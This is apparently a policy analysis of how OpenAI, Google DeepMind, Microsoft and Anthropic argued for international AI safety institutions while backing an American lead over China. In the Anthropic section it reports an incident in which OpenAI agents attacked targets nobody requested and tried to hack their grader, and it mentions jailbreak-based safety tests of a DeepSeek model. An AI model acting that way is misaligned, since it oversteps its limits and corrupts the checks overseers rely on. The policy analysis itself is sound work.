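The 2024 article asked for more data centres and clearer export rules, both useful to OpenAI, which needed computing power and foreign customers. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) called global expansion one key to making OpenAI's huge investments pay off. The forum that Altman promoted at the G7 also had a commercial use. The Trump administration had just cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and Lehane hoped that common standards would secure "continued access" for other countries, an assurance OpenAI would want for its own customers.

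This evidence is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI's need for money grew throughout the period and would have coincided with a change of message at almost any date. That need also does little to explain why a company would ask for limits on its most valuable future product, though a limit that applied to everyone would keep competitors from overtaking it. Fear of the technology may explain the request better. By November, after a security incident in July involving an OpenAI model and the AI company Hugging Face, Altman was calling for more caution across the industry. In an interview covered by Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, he said it would be "very bad" if companies treated the next four years like the last four. But he had revived the IAEA idea in February, so the incident can explain only why he was more urgent in the autumn.

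Most plausibly, OpenAI's commercial needs made the democratic message useful from 2024 on, and events in Washington affected how much the company emphasized each message. Altman may also have believed everything he said. OpenAI's public statements cannot show whether he did, because the view that helped its business was also one that many Americans sincerely held.

### A return to 2023 or a new position

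OpenAI dropped very little outright. Over eight years, its main positions developed as follows:

| Position | First stated | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| Stop competing with a safety-minded project near success | 2018 | Missing from the April 2026 principles |
| An international authority like the IAEA | May 2023 | One option among several in July 2024; revived in February 2026 |
| A shared limit on AI capabilities | May 2023, as a yearly rate of improvement | Proposed in November 2026, relative to human intelligence |
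| A part for China in setting safety rules | June 2023 | Reduced to dialogue in 2024; a seat offered in May 2026 |
| An American-led coalition to keep democratic AI ahead | July 2024 | Central in 2025; kept beside the cooperation message in 2026 |

OpenAI's 2026 position is new, though it takes much from the company's 2023 position. The authority proposed in 2023 had no leading country and would have applied to every project above the threshold. Most of the 2026 proposals put the United States in charge, and Altman's July version rewards members with access to the technology. That access is attractive to countries that can buy American AI, but less so to China, which is building its own AI and which OpenAI wanted to exclude from democratic AI systems in March 2025.

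Of the two proposals closest to OpenAI's 2023 position, Altman and Brockman's essay brings back shared limits but does not include an inspector. The terms Altman gave Fortune include oversight, and even allow for Chinese oversight of American developers, but he gave them in an interview, and ten days later OpenAI asked Washington to lead. To show Beijing that it stands by Altman's terms, OpenAI could ask the US government in writing to let an international body that includes China inspect the company's data centres.

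## Google and Microsoft between global institutions and American leadership

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014, called for international AI bodies in October 2023, five months after OpenAI suggested an inspectorate for superintelligence. He told the Guardian he would start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists review climate research and report to governments. Later he wanted an AI safety version of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and perhaps one day a counterpart to the IAEA "which actually audits these things", according to an extract published by OODA Loop. Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* (2023) also reported his warning that no existing institution was "directly applicable" to AI.

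By 2025 he had proposed a third body above the laboratory and the auditor. The laboratory would do the research, and the auditor would look for unsafe projects elsewhere and deal with them. The third body would resemble the United Nations, and many countries would decide through it how the world should use and deploy advanced AI.

### Two versions of a CERN for AI

In 2023 Hassabis used the CERN comparison to describe international research on AI safety. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would support a pause in developing bigger models if every other company agreed to one. He replied, "I think so," and extended the comparison to building AGI, saying he had always hoped the best scientists would work together on the final steps in an international CERN.

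Google would give up little for the first version. It could lend researchers and provide some access to its models while it continued to develop Gemini. The second would require Google to hand its most valuable project to an organisation it did not control, just as that project was about to succeed.

CERN is a poor guide to how to persuade a company to do that. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, says that 23 member states, all European except Israel, fund the laboratory because particle physics equipment is prohibitively expensive. No company was already running a large collider for profit. In AI, companies own the data centres and employ many of the best researchers, so governments would have to buy them out, compel them or build something to match. CERN's founding convention also bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results. Publication would be awkward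 for a laboratory working on the last steps to AGI, since Hassabis worries about keeping powerful systems away from dangerous users.

The comparison does suggest one way to involve China. China is not a member of CERN, but Chinese institutes take part in its experiments. An AI laboratory could similarly accept Chinese scientists without giving Beijing a vote on its budget or direction. This arrangement might be enough for shared safety research, but it would hardly satisfy Beijing if the laboratory were building AGI.

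The IAEA presents nearly the opposite difficulty. China is a member, but the agency's most intrusive inspections are for countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which of their civilian facilities to offer for inspection. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the United States and China, which nuclear inspectors mostly leave alone.

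Researchers at Google DeepMind have worked on these problems in more detail than Hassabis has in interviews. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a paper whose other contributors included academics and an OpenAI researcher, proposed four bodies:

| Proposed body | Existing comparison | Main job | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | IPCC | Establish a scientific position on AI's opportunities and risks | Little research to draw on; political interference |
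| Advanced AI Governance Organization | IAEA; International Civil Aviation Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance | Keeping up with the technology; persuading countries to take part |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Give underserved societies access to advanced AI | The same systems can do harm |
| AI Safety Project | CERN | Give leading researchers models and computing power for safety work | Getting access to companies' models; taking safety researchers away from companies |

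They proposed a modest version of CERN, limited to safety research. They wrote that the inspectorate would find monitoring across major geopolitical divides highly difficult, but that the great powers might share an interest in safe systems, and that a regime dealing only with smaller rivalries might be feasible.

Ho and colleagues also listed "control inputs" as a job for an international body, meaning that it would control the chips, data and models that go into dangerous systems. As an existing example, they gave the American, Japanese and Dutch restrictions on selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. To China, this looks like a safety function that three countries already perform against it. An institution that took over this function would have to decide whether to lift the restrictions or administer them, and China would presumably join only if it expected the institution to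 lift them.

None of this committed Google to anything, because the paper was research and Hassabis was answering interviewers. His Davos answer also depended on every other company pausing, which nobody expected, so he could say yes with no risk that Google would soon have to stop work. The answer is still slight evidence about his motives, because someone who thought his company was about to win and cared only about winning would have had reason to say no.

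### The pledge that Google dropped

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project. The principles set out seven aims and listed four kinds of AI that Google would not build: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technologies designed mainly to injure people, surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose violated international law and human rights. Google said at the time that it would keep working with the armed forces in other areas.

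On 4 February 2025, Google replaced that document. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced the change in Google's *Responsible AI*, which was mostly about an annual report and an updated safety framework. The new principles had three broad headings: bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. They left out the list of excluded uses, and the announcement did not mention its removal.

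The two executives explained the change to the principles by citing a global competition for AI leadership in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape. They wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that would, among other things, support national security.

Google now judges each project by whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. It can therefore agree to build a weapon that it thinks would do more good than harm, which its old rule prohibited. It still promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. This limits what it can build but leaves room for most of what a democratic government's armed forces might want to buy.

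In an interview that spring with Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Hassabis denied that he had compromised. He said the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win. He also pointed out that anyone could now download capable models such as DeepSeek's, so Google's refusal to supply general-purpose AI would keep it from few people. For specialised work he preferred cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought Google had a moral duty to help. These are serious arguments, and an engineer who disliked weapons work could accept most of them. But his claim that nothing had changed about the principles is hard to defend, because Google still weighed benefits against risks but had dropped its list of things it would refuse to do whatever the balance.

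The interview also covered Google's contractual pledge not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, which Hassabis had obtained when Google bought the lab. Perrigo reported that the pledge no longer held and that Google was selling services containing DeepMind's AI to militaries, including those of the United States and Israel.

Ten days after Google published the new principles, Axios ran *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), based on an interview Hassabis had given at the AI summit in Paris. He said that rules for AI had to be international, since "otherwise you'll get nations competing", and he thought a race would make AI harder to keep safe. Yet he had just signed a document that treated the race as a fact and said democracies should win it. The two positions are consistent if he thought democracies should lead until the world agreed on rules. He told Axios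 he had no specific recipe for reaching such an agreement, and the American and British governments had refused to sign the summit's closing statement.

A foreign official should be careful about what she infers from the dropped pledge, because it was about weapons and surveillance. A company can supply an air force and still want a worldwide limit on superintelligence. The episode is better evidence of how Google treats its own promises. Google wrote the 2018 list alone, nobody outside the company could enforce it, and Google removed it when the reasons for it seemed weaker. If Google promised restraint towards China in the same form, the official would have to ask what would stop it from dropping that promise too.

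### An American body first

In June 2025, Hassabis told an audience in London that "some form of international cooperation" was the most important thing, because the technology crosses all borders. He thought cooperation would be difficult given the geopolitics at the time, according to The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’* (2025).

By the summer of 2026 Hassabis was promoting narrower, American-led arrangements. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* reported that he and Amodei had called at the G7 summit for a US-led coalition. On 14 July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed an American standards body for the most capable models, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. The firms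 it supervises fund it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it.

Any developer whose model scored above a threshold on tests set by the new body would count as a "Frontier Lab". At first these developers would voluntarily hand over their models up to 30 days before release. The body would examine each model for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that it deceived people or tried to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the American market. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

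This would bind Google more than anything in its 2018 principles did, since an outsider could keep Gemini off its most important market. It would still leave a large gap, because a test before release does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, for example to write the code for its next model. Hassabis names recursively self-improving systems as a coming danger, and these might do most of their improving before anyone asked to release them. Only the power to coordinate a slowdown would cover these systems, and his essay does not say what would trigger its use.

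The essay does not mention China, but its proposed rules could apply to frontier models from any country. Chinese developers would then submit unreleased models for examination by an organisation that worked with the US government and its National Laboratories on tests related to national security. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), most of the board would be independent experts, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Neither the essay nor the Axios article mentions a seat for another country's government.

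It is unclear why China would heed an American standards body. Access to the American market is one possible reason, but it is a weak one for a developer that sells mainly at home, and weaker still for one that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. Hassabis suggested another, telling Axios that being tested would carry prestige. A Chinese laboratory might like that prestige, but Beijing seems less likely to let it send its best model to Washington for testing.

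A better argument for starting in the United States, which Hassabis does not quite make, is that Washington cannot credibly offer China a joint slowdown without a way to make its own companies slow down. A domestic body with the power to test models and coordinate a pause would give American negotiators something to offer. Hassabis calls his scheme a starting point for shared international standards and hopes it will spur other countries towards a consensus on the most serious risks. If so, the important question is whether the United States would reopen the rules when China joined the talks, or ask China to accept rules the Americans had already written.

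Judging from the public record, Hassabis worked harder for this plan than for the global ones. He spent months briefing the Trump administration, the heads of other laboratories and European officials, and he wanted the body running before the end of 2026. Axios did not list any Chinese officials among those he had briefed. He may simply have chosen his audience based on what he thought was possible. The CERN for AGI was still his dream in January, but in July he had a design and a deadline for the American body, as well as appointments in Washington to discuss it.

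On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his call for the industry to slow down, and Hassabis supported it the same day. Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", that the details needed work, and that his own standards body served the same purpose, according to NDTV's *Governments Should Listen* (2026). Amodei's first step was for each company to give outside evaluators the kind of permanent access an employee has, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Hassabis's post made no such commitment for Google. The coverage left unclear which role he was speaking in, since NDTV called him DeepMind's chief executive, while Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* called him its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

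He may have had a good reason to point to the standards body instead of promising to slow down. Hindustan Times noted, citing Bloomberg, that antitrust authorities might not let companies coordinate the pace of development. Competitors who agree to delay better products can look like a cartel, and they would be safer making such an agreement through a federally supervised body. But antitrust law does not stop Google from admitting evaluators on its own.

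### Microsoft's layers and licences

Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* on 25 May 2023, three days after OpenAI proposed an international authority for superintelligence. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and main spokesman on public policy, introduced the paper, which began instead with products and national law.

The blueprint divided AI into three layers and proposed different rules for each. The top layer consists of applications, the products that people use. Microsoft wanted courts and regulators to apply existing laws to these, so that a bank would be just as accountable for discrimination if it used AI. The middle layer consists of the powerful models underneath. A developer of the most capable ones would need a licence, preferably from a new government agency, and would have to tell the regulator in advance about large training runs, assess the risks and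 have both its own staff and outsiders test the model before release. The bottom layer is the data centres. Their operators would also need a licence to run the most capable models, and getting one would depend on their security and perhaps on their compliance with export controls.

Microsoft also proposed a duty modelled on the requirement that banks know their customers. Companies that provided powerful AI would have to know which cloud their models ran on and who used them, and to label the content AI produced. For AI that controlled critical infrastructure such as electricity grids, Microsoft wanted emergency brakes that would let people take back control.

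This scheme would have imposed duties on Microsoft at every layer, because it sells applications, trains models and runs data centres. In September 2023 Smith told a Senate subcommittee that he supported a licensing framework drafted by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. Congress could have acted on this support, so it carries more weight than a speech about the distant future. Its weight is limited, however, because a licence is easier to obtain for a company with Microsoft's lawyers and security staff than for a small competitor.

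The licences would have been national, so they would have affected Chinese developers mainly when those developers sold in America or rented American computing power. Checks on customers would have helped the US government identify those who rented. Like the chip controls in the paper by Ho and colleagues, the licences and customer checks could have served both safety and the American lead.

In June 2023, Microsoft's Brad Smith proposed an international system for AI similar to the one used in aviation, so that an AI system certified as safe in one country could qualify as safe in another. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets common safety standards, and national authorities certify aircraft and airlines. An airliner can then fly from Brussels to New York without a refit.

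In May 2024, Microsoft published *Global Governance: Goals and Lessons for AI*, a book that drew lessons from existing institutions, including ICAO and CERN. It set three goals for global governance: managing risks of worldwide significance, making national rules work together, and spreading the benefits of AI widely.

China belongs to ICAO, so an AI body modelled on ICAO could admit China without much argument, partly because it would require little of its members. ICAO audits how governments supervise aviation and leaves the inspection of airlines to national authorities. Under an AI version, an American agency would inspect Microsoft's data centres and a Chinese agency would inspect Alibaba's. Each country would have to trust the other's regulator. This works tolerably well for airliners because both countries want them to be safe, but it would work less well for AI models that either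 government might want to use against the other.

### American AI as an export

On 3 January 2025, Smith published "The Golden Opportunity for American AI", an essay addressed in effect to the incoming Trump administration. He wrote that Microsoft expected to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year, more than half of it in the United States. He wanted the federal government to fund basic research, help Americans learn to use AI and promote American AI exports to allies and friends, and he warned against heavy-handed regulation.

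Much of the essay was about China. Smith wrote that China had begun offering developing countries subsidised access to scarce chips and promising to build them data centres. He thought countries that built on Chinese AI would probably keep using it, because technology markets favour the first to enter, and he wanted American companies to move faster.

He told senators much the same on 8 May 2025, at a Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race. He argued that the winner would be the side whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely, and that the other side would find it hard to displace that technology. He also said that Microsoft barred its employees from using DeepSeek's app, citing the risk that data would go to China and that propaganda would shape the app's answers.

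Microsoft had already acted on this view. In April 2024 it invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that had worked with Chinese suppliers, including Huawei. G42 moved away from Chinese equipment, and the two companies gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. A month later they announced a data centre in Kenya. The investment came before Smith's essay and Trump's return, so Microsoft was not simply adapting its language to a new president. But the investment was also good business, so Microsoft might have made it even without a view on China.

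The 2023 blueprint and the 2025 essay do not flatly contradict each other, because Smith could want licences for a few very capable models and still object to burdensome rules for everything else. But he gave licensing less prominence than in 2023, when he argued for a new agency and a list of duties. In January 2025 he worried about regulation and slow exports as obstacles. Microsoft had also wanted systems certified in one country to qualify in another in 2023, whereas in 2025 Smith was asking countries to choose a supplier.

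Microsoft returned to the earlier theme in July 2026 by supporting Hassabis's standards body. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the plan, as did Altman and several investors, according to Peers in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Offering to send the body Microsoft's next model before release would have been stronger evidence of support than praise, which required little of the company.

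### What Microsoft has in China

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Microsoft has spent decades in China. It opened an office in Beijing in 1992 and a research laboratory there in 1998. In 2015 four researchers at the laboratory published residual networks, a method for training much deeper neural networks. Engineers still use the method in most large models. Microsoft has a local company, 21Vianet, run its cloud service in mainland China to comply with Chinese rules. Google moved its search engine out of the mainland in 2010.

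Microsoft has little to lose in China, so its business there probably does little to make its calls for cooperation more believable in Beijing. In June 2024 Smith told a House committee that China brought in about 1.5% of Microsoft's revenue. On sales of $245 billion that year, this is about $3.7 billion, less than a twentieth of what the company planned to spend on AI data centres the following year. Microsoft had also asked hundreds of its engineers in China to consider moving abroad.

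Microsoft's Beijing laboratory may matter more than its sales because scientists who have worked together for years can tell whether the other side's tests are serious, and a shared safety project would need such people. Microsoft's history in China also draws suspicion in Washington. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that engineers in China had been helping to maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems, supervised by American "digital escorts" who often lacked the skills to check their work. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work. The suspicion gives Microsoft a particular reason to emphasise American leadership in public, whatever it privately thinks about working with Chinese researchers.

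### A laboratory with an owner and a cloud with many customers

Hassabis does not run a government relations department as Smith does, and he describes himself as a scientist first. His proposals seem to come from someone who thinks about the final steps to AGI and wants time to get them right. This is a reason to believe him, and he has said similar things for years to audiences with different interests. But Alphabet owns the data centres and would have to sign any agreement to slow down. The pledge he obtained in 2014 was probably the strongest that a laboratory could get from its buyer, and it lapsed within about a decade. Even a rival government that trusted Hassabis completely would have to consider what Alphabet would do with a model that was ready to sell.

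Smith, by contrast, is Microsoft's president and can speak for the whole company, so his statements more clearly represent its policy. His proposals also suit Microsoft's business. A cloud company with government customers on every continent saves money if one set of tests is valid everywhere, and it gains if those governments prefer American suppliers. Smith may be sincere about both cooperation and American leadership, but because both serve Microsoft commercially, his statements alone are little evidence of what he would support if it lost the company money.

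The two companies also mean different things by winning. For Google DeepMind, it largely means building the most capable system, so a shared limit on capability would remove much of what there is to win. Smith measures winning by the number of customers. A limit would hurt Microsoft somewhat, because it trains its own models and has a large stake in OpenAI, but it could still rent out computing power and sell existing models, and its business might even become more predictable. Microsoft could therefore probably accept a joint slowdown more easily than Google could. An agreement that opened Kenya or the Emirates to Chinese data centres on equal terms would be much harder for Microsoft to accept, and this might be among the first things Beijing asked for in return for a slowdown.

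## Anthropic's call to slow down and to widen the American lead

Anthropic calls for international safety cooperation and for an American lead in the same texts, while OpenAI, Google and Microsoft mostly made the two calls on different occasions. Dario Amodei has explained at length how the two fit together. His explanation has changed since 2024, but throughout he has asked the US government to keep advanced chips away from China.

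### The lead before the slowdown

Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024) is mostly about the good that powerful AI could do, such as curing diseases. In its section on peace and governance, he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its own supply of chips, develop AI quickly and deny chips and chip-making equipment to its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped that even its strongest adversaries would eventually be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the same offer, so China could gain from the plan only after it gave up competing.

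In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei predicted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that building it would take millions of chips, which American companies would certainly have. If China had them too, he feared it would put more of its talent and money into military uses and take a commanding lead. If China did not have them, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 advanced chips, but he did not think this showed that export controls had failed, because smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but would struggle to hide a hundred billion.

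The January essay called for neither talks with China nor slower development. It did say the controls were meant to keep China from gaining military dominance, not to deny it the medical and scientific benefits of AI. But Amodei did not rule out American dominance. In the outcome he preferred, the United States and its allies might take a "commanding and long-lasting lead on the global stage". Jordan Schneider discussed the tension between the controls and sharing AI's benefits with China when he interviewed Amodei for ChinaTalk.

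For the rest of 2025, the company stated both aims without making one depend on the other. After the Paris AI summit in February, Anthropic listed the risks of AI and the need for democracies to keep the lead as separate topics for the next summit. In September it stopped selling its services to companies under Chinese control, wherever they were based. In a statement that autumn on American AI leadership, Anthropic stressed its agreement with the Trump administration, including its support for expanding energy supplies "in order to win the AI race".

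### A lead to spend on caution

Amodei connected the two aims in "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on AI's dangers published in January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". He ranked AI companies as the next danger after authoritarian governments, though he admitted this was awkward for him to say. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his central demand was that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic opponents.

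He thought authoritarian states would keep developing AI even if democracies stopped, so he ruled out stopping or slowing down substantially. But he thought keeping chips from those states for a few years would give democracies extra time to build AI more carefully. This is still Anthropic's main reason for holding both positions.

Invented figures show how the argument is meant to work. Suppose American and Chinese developers advance at the same pace, with the Americans 12 months ahead. If the Americans slow to half that pace to leave time for safety work and the Chinese don't slow down, the lead shrinks by six months a year and is gone after two years. If tighter chip controls also slow the Chinese developers to three-quarters of their old pace, the lead shrinks by only three months a year and lasts four years.

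The argument works only if the American companies slow down. If they keep their old pace, the same controls widen the lead by three months a year and add little to safety.

### Two scenarios for 2028

In its May 2026 paper on 2028, Anthropic argued that an American lead would benefit safety. It said that in a close race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also argued that Chinese developers were less careful. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In tests by CAISI, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

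In the paper's good scenario, Washington stops chip smuggling, blocks Chinese companies from using foreign data centres and curbs distillation. China then has no model that matches the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and the United States gains "significant leverage" to get Beijing to cooperate on AI governance and trade. In the bad scenario, Washington does not act and Chinese developers trail by only a few months. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries, and Chinese military hackers get further into American infrastructure.

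Anthropic estimated the American lead at "at least several months", so the 12 to 24 months it hoped for would be a large increase. It thought this was possible mainly because of the American advantage in computing power. It cited a forecast that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

The paper did not call for American companies to slow down. It called for the chip controls, the action against distillation, and help exporting American AI, all of which a company that cared only about winning could also have requested. In its good scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, so American companies would not yet have used any of it to slow development. The "breathing room" it describes is time for democracies to set the rules.

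A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei did ask for restraint at home. He wanted a law requiring outside tests of the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The law would let the government block a model that failed, much as America's aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft. He added that stricter measures might soon be necessary, but he did not want to adopt them yet.

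On foreign policy, Amodei returned to the coalition he had proposed in 2024. Its members would share chips freely with one another and deny them to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules, and defend one another with AI. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression. China would therefore have to change how its government treats its citizens as well as how its companies test models. Joining an inspectorate such as the IAEA requires much less. Amodei also proposed banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, but accepted that there was a legitimate case for using them against foreign adversaries. The ban might reassure Americans, but it would do nothing to reassure the Chinese military.

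### The plan of September 2026

In late July 2026, Amodei signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it (Fortune, 2026). On 12 September, he said the time had come to slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident in July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

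Under his remedy, which he called pacing, companies would continue to train models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He thought researchers could now learn a great deal from existing models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

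Amodei's plan had three steps. The first was for every leading company to let outside evaluators work among its staff, which Anthropic immediately agreed to do. The evaluators might come from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Amodei regarded this step as the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

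In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevented this. China first constrained the plan at this step, as Amodei acknowledged that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). He therefore wanted to keep that lead "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported that his requests to policymakers included no sales of advanced AI chips to China and a crackdown on smuggling and unauthorised distillation.

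In the third step, the United States and other democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". Amodei divided this coordination into four ascending levels. He considered an agreement on the pace of AI development, perhaps with a pause in developing the most advanced models while governments worked it out, but called it unlikely. Each government would have to know how fast the other's companies were developing AI, and he warned that compliance would be hard to verify. The incident channel that the United States and China announced two weeks later is far less demanding, because a country can report an accident without opening its laboratories to inspection.

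The essay's language about China was harsh. A freelance policy adviser argued in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), that it was unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had used the terms "grave danger" and "militarily existential". Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war and noted that Amodei had told CBS News he held "a hawkish position on China". Amodei might answer that he was writing for Americans, who would not accept a call to slow down from someone who seemed relaxed about China, but people in Beijing could also read the essay.

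Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had demonstrated it. He asked how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh them. The buffer argument depends only on the weaker claim that American companies would hurry if China were close behind. That argument is harder to sustain if China will not accept permanent second place, as Salib (2026) expects in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*.

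### Five principles and three bills

On 30 November 2026, the day OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence, Amodei published Part 2 of his essay. It outlined a US law with five elements, whereas OpenAI's proposal had left out governments. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and auditing, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and provide for pacing the most advanced models more generally. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these rules voluntarily.

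Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quoted him as wanting the federal law to be mainly a floor that states could exceed. Complying with it would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it caused. Both conditions would expose Anthropic to more regulation and more damages claims, which is some evidence that the company was not simply looking for convenient rules. Mowshowitz supported the principles but doubted that the first two would have much effect, because a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little.

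In addition to the five principles, Amodei supported three export-control bills. The MATCH bill would press allies to match American restrictions on chip-making equipment, the AI Overwatch bill would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, and the Chip Security bill would require exported chips to include a way to check their location. Amodei answered the objection that China would overtake the United States if it slowed down by saying that the United States had other ways to restrain China and was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. This answer weakens the case that the bills are urgent, though a longer lead would still allow a longer slowdown.

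Amodei continued to reject a pause, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first. Mowshowitz understood him to be rejecting a pause that China did not join, and wanted him to say whether he would favour one that included everyone. Amodei's other two reasons suggest that he would not, since neither the benefits of AI nor his belief that companies can build it safely depends on what China does. So Beijing could not count on Anthropic's support for a full pause even if it offered to stop its own developers.

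### What changed in two years

In January 2025 Amodei wrote that he did not see DeepSeek's staff as adversaries and called them "smart, curious researchers". He declined to take a position on reports that Chinese companies were distilling Western models. By May 2026 Anthropic was calling distillation by Chinese laboratories "systematic industrial espionage". The company still said it respected China's AI researchers, but it now criticized the laboratories that employed them as well as the Chinese government.

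Anthropic also became more willing to deal with the Chinese government while its view of Chinese companies hardened. In May 2026 it supported dialogue with Chinese experts "when possible". By November Amodei was asking the United States to pursue coordination with China and praising the White House for the incident channel. In 2025 the company had spoken of winning the AI race. In a May 2026 paper it warned that the word "race" wrongly suggested a finish line, though it ended the paper by hoping that democracies would be "winning in 2028".

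The largest change concerns AI that builds better AI. In January 2025 Amodei thought it might turn a temporary American lead into a "durable advantage". In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic still expected an advantage in chips to compound in this way. In September Amodei named the same process as his first reason for slowing down, and in November he wanted a law to keep it from running at full speed.

An America-only limit would therefore give up part of what he had once hoped to gain from the lead. A rival government can learn more from this proposal than from another call for dialogue, because a company that wanted lasting dominance would have little reason to make it. But the speed limit was still an early outline in an essay, while Congress already had the text of the three export-control bills.

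## Whether a lead over China makes a joint slowdown easier or harder

Anthropic and Bessent have both argued that the American lead makes safety cooperation with China possible. If they are right, a company that asks for both cooperation and a lead is following one strategy, whatever its motives. Their argument combines two claims: that a country far enough ahead can slow down without being overtaken, and that it can use its lead to bargain for a slowdown by both sides. The United States might be far enough ahead to slow down alone but still be unable to get China to slow down too.

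### How far behind Chinese developers are

In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers were about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Chinese developers can draft by distilling American models, adopting methods that American companies have shown to work, buying training data for much less a few months after it first goes on sale, and stealing secrets.

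The shorter estimate rests mainly on work by Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, which found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. The longer estimate draws on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, which started from the gap in computing power. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP calculated that this should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past. It then estimated that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

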